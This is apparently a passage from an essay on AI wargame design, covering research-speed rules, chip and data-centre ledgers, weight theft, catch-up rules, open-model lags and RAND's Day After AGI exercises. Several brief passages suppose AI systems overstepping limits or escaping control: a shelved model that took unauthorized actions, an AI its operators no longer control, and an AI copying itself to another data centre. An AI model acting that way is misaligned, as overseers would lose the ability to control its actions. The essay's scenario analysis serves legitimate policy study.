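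The Next Web also reports Anthropic's claim that Claude writes 80 per cent of the company's code, but that share doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If writing code took a quarter of researchers' time, and AI did all of it instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.33 times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the parts of a process that stay slow limit the speed of the whole.

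Kokotajlo and Lifland don't accept the law as a strict limit. They argue that an AI that only chose much better experiments could more than double progress, even if each experiment took as long to carry out as before. The argument is sound, but it depends on AI having better research taste than people do. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview's decisions were better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. That advantage is still some way short of doubling the value of every experiment.

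Cunningham and colleagues also try to work out whether the feedback already sustains itself. They measure capability with an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. They estimate that AI research accelerates without extra people or chips only if each additional point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. If AI made no difference to productivity then and the fourfold gain is real now, each point has raised productivity by about 9 per cent. They think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, so the true figure may be lower.

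This converts directly into the game rule. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index. Each point raises research effort by 9 per cent, so effort rises by nearly half, but it would have to double for progress to keep its pace. With $r$ at 1, $a$ is therefore about 0.56, and each doubling takes roughly a third longer than the last.

But the value of a point is probably rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. In their METR note, Whitfill and Cunningham list many possible bottlenecks but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

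For a game set in late 2026, a starting multiplier of about 1.5 seems reasonable, though anything from 1.2 to 2 is defensible. A multiplier of 4 is too high because it describes how productive staff feel, and their experiments still have to wait for chips. The designer could start with $a$ at 0.5 and $r$ at 1.2, which gives doublings that slow down, and raise $a$ by 0.1 each turn. Progress would start to feed itself in the fifth turn, when $a$ reaches 0.9, but players would see no sign of the change on the table.

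## Chips and data centres as a limit on research

The self-improvement rule reduces a shortage of chips to one number, $a$, which the designer chooses before play. If a game counts chips instead, players can change the shortage by buying chips, blocking a rival's purchases or bombing chip factories. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, gives two good reasons to count chips. Leading AI companies spend far more on compute than on researchers or data. Chips are also physical, so a government can control their movement much more easily than the spread of ideas.

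### A wargame about Taiwan's chips

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, ran an online game about chip supply in April 2021. According to CNAS's *When the Chips Are Down* (2022), 30 people from government, industry and civil society formed teams for the United States, China and Taiwan. The scenario began in January 2025. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, had stopped production at three factories after engineers found corrupted code and couldn't tell whether it was a fault or an attack. The stoppage lasted two months and caused a worldwide shortage. The teams then played four moves, each covering a year.

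Every order included an action, a target and an intended effect. For example, China could order a cyber attack on the air filters of a TSMC factory to stop it making a particular chip. CNAS staff decided whether orders worked, using written rules and a simple model of the chip industry. The model tracked five scores: public sentiment, the technology each country used, the financial health of its companies, the number of chips made in a year, and the number customers wanted.

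Scoring output and demand separately was a good decision, because a shortage can start with either. But output counted the chips made, not those that reached AI laboratories, so an AI game would also need to track who gets them.

CNAS (2022) drew four main findings from the game, two of which depend heavily on its design. One is that China is likely to use pressure short of war to gain control of Taiwan's chip industry. CNAS had built the game to explore how China could do this. The other is that neither the United States nor Taiwan could stop China alone. The rules gave joint actions a better chance of success than solo ones, so teams that acted alone were likely to do badly.

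The other two findings are more informative because they depend more on the players' choices. Taiwan's team held on to its dominance in chips, believing that other countries would protect an island they depended on. This put it at odds with the US team, which had assumed that Taiwan would go along with its plans. The US team wanted to bring Taiwanese chip engineers to safety in America, but Taiwan's team resisted because it feared a brain drain (Barnes, 2022, *How the computer chip shortage could incite a US conflict with China*). Talks about building the most advanced factories outside Taiwan also failed (Zafar, *TSMC Chip Production Disrupted For Two Months In Imaginary Simulation Studying Competition*). CNAS had given the teams different objectives, so some conflict was inevitable, but the US team evidently hadn't expected this much. CNAS ran the game only once and acknowledges that the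 outcome is one possible future.

Later exercises have also focused on industry and national security. *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* (Martin, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) describes a RAND exercise on Taiwan's chips with US officials and companies that rely on those chips. *Rehearsing the EU's Response to Semiconductor Supply Disruptions* (Institut Montaigne, 2025) describes an exercise with officials from all 27 EU member states.

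A Taiwanese exercise in 2023 found that a blockade lasting more than three months could halt chip production, because some of the chemicals and gases that factories need have expiry dates, Digitimes reported. An AI game with three-month rounds could use this figure by having a blockade delay deliveries in the first round and start closing factories in the second. Players would then have one round to negotiate before the damage became much worse.

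### Invading for chips in Intelligence Rising

Compute became highly contentious in most games of Intelligence Rising, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues. In about a third of the most recent games they studied, China invaded Taiwan, mainly because of compute, and seized TSMC's factories. The invasion set American and other Western companies back significantly, because they could get chips only from factories elsewhere. China sometimes gained computing power, if it managed to restart production.

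The designers later added a separate rule for compute. Before that, the game did not distinguish a team that had lost its chip supply from one whose researchers had resigned, although the first needs a factory or a supplier and the second needs to recruit.

The invasions are weak evidence about what China would do. In January 2022, Bonny Lin of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, told Barnes that chips would not be among China's top three reasons for using force against Taiwan. That was before the boom in AI spending, so chips may matter more to Beijing now. But she also pointed to the political and military harm China would risk by invading, and the boom hasn't reduced that. In Intelligence Rising, players use up points of hard power when they take military action, and people give up points more easily than lives. Players also know the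 game is about AI, so chips look like the obvious thing to fight over.

The game usually has no Taiwanese team, so the facilitator has to decide whether Taiwan's engineers flee, whether anyone destroys the factories before China reaches them, and whether production restarts. CNAS's game suggests that a person playing Taiwan might make choices that neither the Americans nor the facilitator expected. If adding a team would take too long, the facilitator could at least write down the odds of a restart before the game. The odds should probably be low, because the factories depend on Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals, and both countries could cut off supplies.

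### Losing chips and losing factories

In one session of the AI Futures Project's exercise, conventional missiles destroyed data centres that held much of the world's compute. Taiwan suddenly became more important, although nothing had happened there.

Control of chip factories matters more when the stock of existing chips is small. Suppose the world has 100 units of chips and makes 2 more a month, so a month's production is 2 per cent of the stock. If missiles destroy 60 units, the same 2 units are 5 per cent of the remaining 40, and whoever controls the factories can change the balance of power two and a half times as fast as before. A discovery could have the same effect if the best new AI systems needed a kind of chip that hardly anyone owned.

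The right numbers depend on how fast production is growing. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) reports that production of AI compute is growing more than threefold a year. If production has tripled every year for a long time, and few chips have gone out of use, the stock consists mostly of recent chips. One month's production is then

$$\frac{\ln 3}{12}\approx 9\%$$

of everything in existence, not 2 per cent. At that rate, the world would replace the 60 lost units in about five months. Closing the factories does more damage, but it takes longer to show. The table starts from 100 units and assumes that Taiwan makes 90 per cent of new chips, roughly TSMC's share of the most advanced ones.

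| What happens at the start | Chips after 6 months | Chips after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 173 | 300 |
| Missiles destroy 60 units | 113 | 240 |
| Taiwan's factories close | 107 | 120 |

After six months, losing the data centres looks about as bad as losing the chip factories. After a year, the world would have twice as many chips if it had lost the data centres as it would if it had lost the factories. A game about an eight-month takeoff would therefore make strikes on data centres look almost as effective as the loss of Taiwan, while a game with two-year turns would make them look minor.

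The table understates the setback for a side that loses data centres, because missiles also destroy buildings and power connections, and new chips are useless until these are replaced. It also relies on production continuing to triple, which may not last. AI companies got many of their chips by outbidding phone makers for space in existing factories, and CNAS finds that they are now reaching the limits of what TSMC can make. A designer who expects growth to level off should use a figure closer to 2 per cent.

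The AI Futures exercise treats a faction's share of the world's compute as the size of its AI workforce, because a company with more chips can run more copies of its AI. In the session with the missile strikes, the five largest factions held about 90 per cent of the compute, so the facilitator could concentrate on a few factions.

Shares can mislead after an attack, though. If OpenAI has 20 of the world's 100 units and missiles destroy 60 units belonging to others, its share rises from 20 to 50 per cent, but it can run no more AIs than before. A facilitator who based research speed on share would wrongly speed up OpenAI's research. Research speed should depend on the number of chips, while share is useful for deciding who would win a struggle between factions.

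### A ledger for one turn

A ledger can be short enough to fill in by hand. Suppose Alder, the laboratory from the imagined game, plays in six-month turns. Each unit of chips needs one unit of power to run, and new chips arrive at the start of the second turn after Alder orders them. All the figures are invented.

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips already owned | 100 | 140 | 170 |
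| Chips arriving | 40 | 30 | 25 |
| Power available | 120 | 180 | 220 |
| Chips running | 120 | 170 | 195 |

In the first turn, Alder has 140 units of chips but can power only 120, so 20 sit idle. From the second turn, it has more power than it can use. Real companies have gone through the same change. According to CNAS, power was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, and chips became the tightest one in 2026. Companies did not all change at once, and Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025. A game that tracks only chips or only power will therefore be wrong for some teams in some turns.

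Alder then puts 40 of its 120 running units into training its next model, 30 into experiments and 50 into serving customers. If each unit that serves customers earns 1 million in a turn and a new unit costs 2 million, Alder earns 50 million and orders 25 units, which arrive in turn 3.

Alder could move 20 units from customers to experiments. It would have 50 units for experiments this turn, but would earn only 30 million and order 15 units. From turn 3, it would have 10 units fewer than otherwise, and by the end of turn 4 it would have lost as much chip time as it gained. If the game ends after turn 3, Alder should move the units, and players who know which turn is last will probably do so. The facilitator can discourage this by keeping the last turn secret.

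Dividing compute is a realistic decision to give players. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in April 2026 that the company's most intense internal conversations were about allocating compute. A designer may also want to let teams raise money from investors, because real laboratories do and because customers will otherwise have too much influence on research.

The ledger can leave out worn-out chips in a game that covers a year or two. CNAS cites data showing that renting an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2023, costs more now than it did several years ago. Meta plans to keep some older data centres running longer because it can't get new servers fast enough.

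### Money buys chips slowly

As of May 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned to spend almost $700 billion on capital projects that year, mostly AI infrastructure. Nvidia and Broadcom reportedly asked TSMC for more production, but TSMC turned them down. Customers have already booked all of TSMC's capacity for its most advanced chips through 2028. A simple game that lets rich players buy as many chips as they like would leave out this limit.

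A new chip factory takes two to four years to build. In Intelligence Rising that is one or two turns, so a player who orders a factory early may well get to use it. In the AI Futures exercise, where each round covers three months, construction takes 8 to 16 rounds, and a session has time for at most eight. A president who responds to a shortage by funding factories will get no chips from them before superintelligence arrives. The facilitator should tell players this before they spend the money, since a real president's advisers would.

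In a short game, players can get more chips mainly by taking them from others. A designer can represent this with a shared pool. If factories make 100 units in a turn and the teams order 150, the simplest rule gives every team two-thirds of its order, while an auction gives the chips to the highest bidders. Neither rule quite fits TSMC, which, according to CNAS, is reserving capacity for customers with a long record of steady orders, such as Apple, even when they pay less. To reflect this, a designer could put teams that have bought chips every turn at the front of the queue. A team that stopped buying during a pause in research would then lose its priority.

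An event card could also cut deliveries when a single component runs short. In 2026, industry analysts reportedly lowered their forecast for Google's production of AI chips from four million to three million because capacity was limited for packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one chip. Memory is also scarce, and the chief executive of SK Hynix, one of the three main manufacturers, has said the shortage could last until 2030.

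A shared pool also changes how export controls work in a game. Each chip sold to China directly leaves one fewer for American laboratories if supply is fixed, but not if it is unlimited. CNAS makes this argument against selling China the H200, an older Nvidia chip that uses the same scarce factory capacity as newer ones. When uncertainty over regulation held up those sales in March 2026, Nvidia moved the capacity to its next generation of chips, which American companies had already ordered.

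People who favour limited sales answer that these sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware and slow the development of Chinese chips. CNAS replies that Beijing is already spending billions on its own chips and that the dependence won't last. Its argument about the immediate cost to American companies is convincing, but nobody can yet know how fast China's industry would grow under each policy. In a game, a secret roll at the start could decide whether refusing sales makes China's factories grow faster, so that the American player faces the same uncertainty as real officials.

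### Where the chips are

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million, and that the American chips would also be better. A designer could start the American side with three times as many chips as China, or more to allow for quality. National totals can hide who can train the largest systems, however.

But CSIS argues that China's ability to pool enough of its compute matters most. If five American companies held equal shares of the 14.3 million chips, each would have about 2.9 million. A Chinese programme that used every chip in the country would have more than any one of them, though the American chips' higher performance would make up some of the difference. To pool its chips, China would have to take them from businesses that use them now and connect data centres that may be far apart.

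Each laboratory should therefore have its own ledger, with a separate rule for merging. For example, a government could combine its laboratories' chips, but a third of the chips would be idle for one turn. An American president could then respond to a Chinese merger with one of his own, and both sides would be vulnerable while they moved their chips.

### Whether better algorithms make up for missing chips

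A game could let laboratories make progress in proportion to their chips, which is easy to run but too strict. Better algorithms let a laboratory get the same results from fewer chips, so a shortage may only delay it. However, researchers usually find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need chips.

One number, $b$, can represent how much research depends on chips. If a laboratory keeps a fraction $f$ of its chips, its research runs at $f^b$ times its old speed. Losing half the chips would therefore halve the speed if $b$ is 1, but would not change it if $b$ is 0.

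The table shows how long a laboratory that got no new chips would take to train a model as good as the best it could have trained before the loss. It assumes that algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues use.

| How much research depends on chips, $b$ | Recovery after losing half its chips | Recovery after losing nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|
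| 0 | 8 months | 2 years |
| 0.5 | 11 months | 6.6 years |
| 1 | 15 months | 21 years |

The choice of $b$ hardly matters in a moderate shortage, because the laboratory recovers within about a year whichever value is used. In a severe shortage, $b$ determines whether the laboratory can still compete. An organiser who wants to test a total ban on chip exports should therefore run the game with more than one value of $b$. If the players are likely to lose only a data centre or two, a single value of 0.5 is enough.

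As with $a$, there is little evidence for any particular value of $b$. Brockman said that every team at OpenAI has people "whose productivity is directly tied to how much compute they have", which suggests that $b$ is well above 0. But he runs a company that is trying to raise money for chips, and he was talking about only some staff.

CNAS finds that more efficient models have not reduced total demand for compute, because companies have used the savings to build larger systems and serve more people. Companies still want more chips when their algorithms improve, but this doesn't show that their research would stop without the extra chips.

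A laboratory can also protect its research by serving fewer customers. If Alder loses 20 of its 120 running units, it can take all 20 from customers and continue its training and experiments as planned. The shortage then reduces its income this turn and its chip deliveries two turns later. Anthropic made a similar choice in March 2026, when compute was short and it tightened its limits on how much customers could use Claude at busy times. A rule that automatically takes chips from research would hide the laboratory's choice and make a blockade seem to work sooner than it would.

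Better algorithms do less to help a laboratory catch up with a rival that still has all its chips. If Birch has twice as many chips as Alder and both use the same new method, both get more from their chips, but Birch can still train a model with twice as much computing as Alder. The method narrows the gap only if Alder keeps it to itself.

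## How rival players catch up

Alder would find it hard to keep a better method to itself. Its rivals can steal the work, hire the people who did it, copy the finished product or come up with the same idea themselves. A game's rules for catching up therefore determine how long a breakthrough benefits the laboratory that made it.

### Why theft is so common in Intelligence Rising

In Intelligence Rising, the usual way to catch up is to steal a rival's weights or secrets. As with other actions, scores and dice determine whether the theft succeeds. A laboratory and a government can use an action to pool their defences, but an unlucky roll can still make the defence fail. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also describe older methods, such as China bribing employees of Western AI companies.

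The rules encourage players to steal research by hacking. A large enough lead in cyber power wins the game, so governments build it up even if they don't plan to steal anything. They can do so in secret, which is harder with military strength. The technology tree offers more cyber power later, through projects such as automated vulnerability discovery. Late in the game, one bloc often leads in cyber power while the other leads in research, so the bloc that is behind in research has both the means and the motive to steal it. Players also seem to feel that hacking breaks fewer norms than military force.

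Real governments would have the same motive, so the game is probably right that they would try. It is a less reliable guide to how often they would succeed, because the designers chose the scores and dice that determine success in the game.

### What the thief of Agent-2 gains

*AI 2027* describes one theft in detail. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, has built Agent-2, an AI that triples the speed of the company's algorithmic research. China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute, and its best laboratory, DeepCent, is about six months behind.

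Chinese spies have worked inside OpenBrain for years and regularly pass on algorithmic secrets. The weights are harder to steal because they are a file of several terabytes on a secure server. In February 2027, attackers with an insider's credentials take about 4 per cent of the file from each of roughly 25 servers, finishing in under two hours. An AI that monitors network traffic detects the theft, and the White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team.

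DeepCent now has a working copy of Agent-2, but it still lacks OpenBrain's chips and has to get the model running efficiently on its own. It also misses OpenBrain's later improvements, which include daily updates to Agent-2 and, a month after the theft, the breakthroughs behind Agent-3. Russia's spies steal algorithmic secrets too, but Russia gains even less because it has no major AI project that could use them.

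Suppose the theft closes a six-month gap at once, and both labs now have an AI that triples research speed. If the thief has a quarter as many chips and $b$ is 0.5, its research goes half as fast as OpenBrain's. Each month, OpenBrain makes three months of ordinary progress and the thief makes one and a half, so the six-month gap returns after four months. A facilitator who raises the thief's capability to match the victim's should therefore calculate their research speeds separately.

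The scenario also contains a good decision for players, which is when to steal weights. China's leaders expect only one chance and must choose between taking Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model. Suppose six turns remain. Agent-1 would raise China's research speed by half, so stealing it now would add three turns' worth of research. If Agent-2 arrives in two turns and triples the speed, stealing it then would add two turns' worth in each of the last four turns, or eight in total. Waiting is better unless tighter security cuts the chance of success to less than three-eighths of its current level, for example from 60 per cent to below 22.5 per cent.

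### Six ways for a breakthrough to spread

Theft can transfer a finished model, but most other channels transfer less. The delays for hiring and copying in this table are rough guesses.

| Channel | What the rival gets | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Weights, method or both | Hours for the theft itself, after long preparation |
| Publication | The method | As long as the rival needs to build and train its own model |
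| Hiring | Know-how, including what didn't work | Months to recruit people and rebuild the work |
| Open weights | A working model, usually weaker than the best | Days after release |
| Copying from a public model | Some of its abilities | Weeks or months after release |
| Independent discovery | At most, the knowledge that it can be done | As long as the rival's own research takes |

Open weights are model parameters that a developer publishes so that anyone with the hardware can run the model. Unlike theft, publishing them helps every team at once, and the developer can't undo it.

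Copying from a public model usually means distillation, in which a laboratory trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic claims that Chinese laboratories have stayed close to American ones only through talent, loopholes in export controls and large-scale distillation. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter, since it sells models that rivals could copy. Even if the claim is right, a game should treat the three causes differently, because talent speeds up a team's own research, loopholes let it obtain chips, and only distillation depends on what its rivals have released.

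In Intelligence Rising, a company that poaches researchers gains more dice but none of their old employer's discoveries. A designer could let poached researchers count double on any project their old employer has completed.

Knowing that a technology is possible can also help a great deal. In the secret roll described earlier, a technology had a 60 per cent chance of being possible, and each attempt had a 30 per cent chance of success if it was. After five failures, a laboratory should put its chance of success on the next attempt at about 6 per cent. If a rival then announces success, that chance rises to 30 per cent, even if the rival reveals nothing about its method.

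Replication times in the real world have varied widely. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares models on the WeirdML benchmark. Meta's open model Llama 3 405B took more than a year to match OpenAI's GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1 appeared four months after o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length, but didn't fully match it. New methods may spread faster than advances that need an enormous training run, though two cases can't establish a pattern.

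### Four catch-up rules

Suppose Alder completes a 400-point project at the end of turn 4, and Birch produces 50 research points a turn. The table shows when Birch completes the same project under different rules.

| Rule | Birch already has 200 points | Birch hasn't started |
|---|---|---|
| No catch-up | Turn 8 | Turn 12 |
| Cheaper research: remaining work costs half | Turn 6 | Turn 8 |
| Fixed delay of two turns | Turn 6 | Turn 6 |
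| Theft: one chance in three each turn | 56% chance by turn 6 | 56% chance by turn 6 |

A fixed delay is the easiest rule to run, but it lets Birch spend its points on something else and still receive Alder's technology on schedule. If every team counts on this, none will want to lead. Alder also can't protect its technology, however much it spends on security.

Reducing the research a follower needs represents publication and hiring better, since the follower still has to do some work and benefits from having started. A theft roll gives players a reason to invest in security, but one lucky roll can wipe out several turns of a rival's work.

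Technology trading, which Master of Orion allows, lets Alder decide when its rivals get the method. It could sell the method for chips or exchange it for a promise to sign a treaty. Trading suits a game about negotiation, but it can speed up progress far more than the designer intended. If four allied teams each complete a different project and then swap, every team gets four technologies after researching only one. A designer can limit this by making each transfer take a turn and occupy some of the recipient's staff.

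For most AI games, the best choice is probably to halve the research a team still needs for anything a rival has made public, and to require a die roll to steal anything the rival has kept secret. Teams would then have to weigh the money and reputation they gain from publishing against the help they give their rivals.

### The same four months at different speeds

Suppose Birch always reaches Alder's level four months after Alder does. At ordinary speed, the length of task that AI can complete doubles every six months. If all progress goes ten times as fast, that length doubles about every 18 days.

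| Speed of progress | Birch's lag in months of ordinary progress | Length of task Alder's AI can do compared with Birch's |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 | 1.6 times as long |
| 3 times | 12 | 4 times as long |
| 10 times | 40 | 100 times as long |

If Birch's AI can do a task that takes a person eight hours, Alder's can do one that takes about 13 at the ordinary speed of progress, which most players would call a tie. At ten times that speed, Alder's AI can do a task that takes 800 hours, or 20 weeks of full-time work. Alder can also use this advantage for four months, more than a full round in the AI Futures Project's exercise, before Birch reaches the same level.

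The four-month lag could shrink, depending on how a player catches up. Recruiting a rival's staff takes about as long as before, because people still have to resign and move. Reproducing a published result could become much quicker. If it takes four months of research at ordinary speed and Birch's research also goes ten times as fast, Birch needs only 12 days. A designer should therefore set hiring delays in calendar months and reproduction delays in months of research at ordinary speed.

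The gap widens fastest when Alder has sped up and Birch hasn't. In the first four months, Alder makes 40 months of progress and Birch makes four. If AI then reaches a ceiling, Birch can eventually close the gap, so Alder's lead matters only if Alder uses it before then.

### How far behind open models are now

The best current evidence on lags is about open-weight models. Epoch AI found that these models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on its capability index, from January to late May 2026. The average lag was three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

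In the four-month estimate, an open model has caught up once the older closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the lag grows to six months. Epoch AI warns that its estimate may be too low, partly because open models tend to do worse on private tests. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

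*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), looks only at hacking. It reports that leading open models lag the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the same leading open model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a longer lag in overall capability than in hacking. More recently, *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its research on the subject, gave a lag in hacking of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3.

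| Test | Open model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Many benchmarks (Epoch AI) | Best available each day | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Separate hacking skills (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Long simulated cyberattacks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Hacking (CAISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Overall capability (CAISI) | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Overall capability (CAISI) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
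| Hacking (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

How far behind a model appears can depend heavily on the choice of tests. In its own tests, CAISI found DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be eight months behind, but it said the model appeared only about two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek selected.

AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results. It also says the results don't predict whether open models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The second warning matters more for a game, because a lag measured during fairly steady progress may not apply after a capability jump.

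A facilitator could roll for the lag each time a laboratory makes an advance. One die plus two gives 3 to 8 months, which covers every figure in the table. For a jump, two dice plus two would give 4 to 14 months. That range is a guess, but it allows for a case like GPT-4, which open developers took more than a year to match.

Leading companies may be much closer to one another than open models are to the best closed ones. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later AI Futures Project scenario, OpenBrain is about a month ahead of its American competitors, while DeepCent is more than six months behind. A game that used the same lag for every pair of teams would leave out this difference.

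### Why teams arrive together

In Intelligence Rising, more than one team often builds AGI or CAIS, the most advanced AI in the game, on the final turn. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe several companies trying to build it at the same time after a breakthrough becomes public. Either one of the teams makes the breakthrough or the facilitator introduces it as an independent discovery.

Long turns make ties likely. If two companies would finish four months apart, and the first is equally likely to finish at any point in a turn, then once turns are longer than four months, the chance that both finish in the same turn rises with the length of the turn.

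| Length of a turn | Chance that both finish in the same turn |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 0% |
| 6 months | 33% |
| 2 years | 83% |

With two-year turns, even companies a year apart would finish in the same turn half the time.

Dice rolls can also help rivals catch up. If two companies each put four units of talent on the project, roll one die per unit and need at least one 5 or 6, each has an 80 per cent chance of success. When at least one succeeds, both do about two-thirds of the time, even without theft. A successful theft while the facilitator resolves the last turn can add another winner.

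Close finishes are plausible in the real world because the measured lags are short. But the game would produce many ties even if the real gap were a year, so its ties are poor evidence of how close a real race would be.

Ties matter in the game because each team rolls separately for safety, and one unsafe system is enough for a bad ending. If each system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, the chance that all are safe falls to 64 per cent with two teams and 51 per cent with three. Separate rolls make sense when teams build their systems independently. But a team that runs stolen weights has the same system as its victim, including the flaws, so one roll should cover both unless the thief retrains it.

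### Internal and public capability

All the measured lags compare open models with closed models that evaluators could test. Epoch AI notes that laboratories sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, which makes the true gap larger than the measured one.

Suppose Alder builds a new model but cancels its release because the model repeatedly took unauthorized actions in internal tests. A game with a single score for Alder would have to either ignore the shelved model or treat it as a product that customers could use and rivals could copy.

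Each laboratory therefore needs an internal level and a public level. Alder might be at 9 internally and 7 publicly. Birch can distil the level-7 model as soon as Alder sells access to it. To match the level-9 model, Birch has to steal it or hire people who worked on it. If Alder delays a release, it protects its lead from copying but gives up income that would pay for chips.

The internal level shouldn't speed up Alder's research automatically. A model that is too unreliable to sell could also be dangerous if Alder ran thousands of copies in its own data centres. Alder's player should have to decide whether to use the model, and if they do, the facilitator should roll for an accident.

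Safeguards can also make a released model less useful to the public than to its developer. CAISI tested versions of Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without some of the safeguards that ordinary customers face, so that it could measure the models' full abilities. A game in which hacking matters may need to give the public version of a model a separate hacking level, lower than the model's general level.

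Players should see only the public capability levels unless they have paid for better information. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself, and the small group that knows its full capabilities includes company leaders, a few dozen American officials and Chinese spies. Congress and the other laboratories would be planning around an older model. A facilitator can reproduce this by privately giving China's player Agent-2's real level while the public scoreboard still shows Agent-1.

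## RAND's Day After AGI exercises: the breakthrough as a premise

In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, the designers decide before the session that AI has made an advance, or that somebody claims it has, and the players advise the US president on what to do. The exercises therefore need no rules for research, chips or theft, and no schedule. The games described so far need at least one of these because the facilitator has to work out how far AI gets during play.

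The method is much older than the current interest in AGI. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes a 1990s exercise about a conflict with Iran. RAND ran the exercise six times over about five months, revising it between runs. RAND had already used the method to study the spread of nuclear weapons.

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, think the effects of AGI are too large and too uncertain for the US government to deal with mainly through policies made in advance. They expect policy to develop through crises instead, so they want officials to rehearse some crises in these exercises.

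### A meeting of the National Security Council

A session lasts two hours and needs 10 to 16 players, who don't have to prepare. In the standard version, they play members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group within the National Security Council that advises the president in an emergency. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting.

Each exercise has two turns. In the first, an expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public information about the crisis and answers their questions. The facilitator then leads a discussion of the government's aims and of several courses of action that the players' fictional staffs have prepared. In the second turn, a new briefing describes later events, which usually make the situation worse, and the players discuss it again. At the end, the facilitator asks them to reconsider their first decisions.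 Some groups also "backcast", working out what the government could have done beforehand to prevent the crisis or limit the damage.

The facilitator has much less power here than in Intelligence Rising, because no action needs a ruling. The expert is the closest thing to an umpire. If a player asks whether the AI can copy itself to another data centre, the expert's answer becomes a fact for the rest of the session.

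A notetaker records the judgments players struggle with, the capabilities they wish the government had, and the playbooks (plans written in advance) they want. RAND then compares notes from several runs of the same scenario.

By October 2025, RAND had completed 52 runs of nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, according to its researcher Rich Girven. That comes to about 13 players per run. Later reports cover more games, but their totals overlap. *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* and *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* each draw on 26 games, and both include games about business and civil society. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* covers 17 games played in Europe or with European scenarios. An undated RAND page, *"Day After" AGI Games*, gives the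 total only as "hundreds".

The format also works for other governments. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members.

### Breakthroughs that players only hear about

In Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times, players first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company says its system has crossed a performance threshold that represents AGI and asks for direct government support.

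The players therefore had to decide how far to believe a foreign deadline and what a company had told them. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players wanted to know whether the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage, and what that advantage would be. They also debated what was holding American companies back. Many recommended more investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

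A player who knew something about the chip industry could have doubted the Chinese deadline, which is too short for building new chip factories. But the exercise doesn't track chips, so players can discuss a shortage of compute, though it can't stop either programme. A $200 billion programme is also less startling now that a few American companies plan to spend more than three times as much in a year.

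Players in Cyber Surprise had slightly better evidence. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article about the six sessions RAND ran in 2025, describes a scenario in which American intelligence learns that China has an AI system called LING MAO, which can analyse and write code and repair its weaknesses. At the same time, American spies start losing their long-standing access to Chinese networks because the flaws they relied on are being fixed at unprecedented speed. The players can't inspect LING MAO, but the lost access suggests that it works.

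Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American factories, banks and telecommunications. Others disrupt Taiwan just before a typhoon that threatens its chip production. The evidence suggests that China is responsible but doesn't prove it. The attacker could also be an AI that its Chinese operators no longer control, or someone else taking advantage of the confusion.

Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use the remaining access before it disappeared, and others raised the possibility of stealing the model. They recommended this without reliable intelligence on what LING MAO could do or how far comparable American models had advanced. The lack of information about American models may partly result from the exercise's format. A real president could ask the heads of the American laboratories the same day, whereas players can learn only what the designers have written or the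 expert improvises.

### Breakthroughs that players see at work

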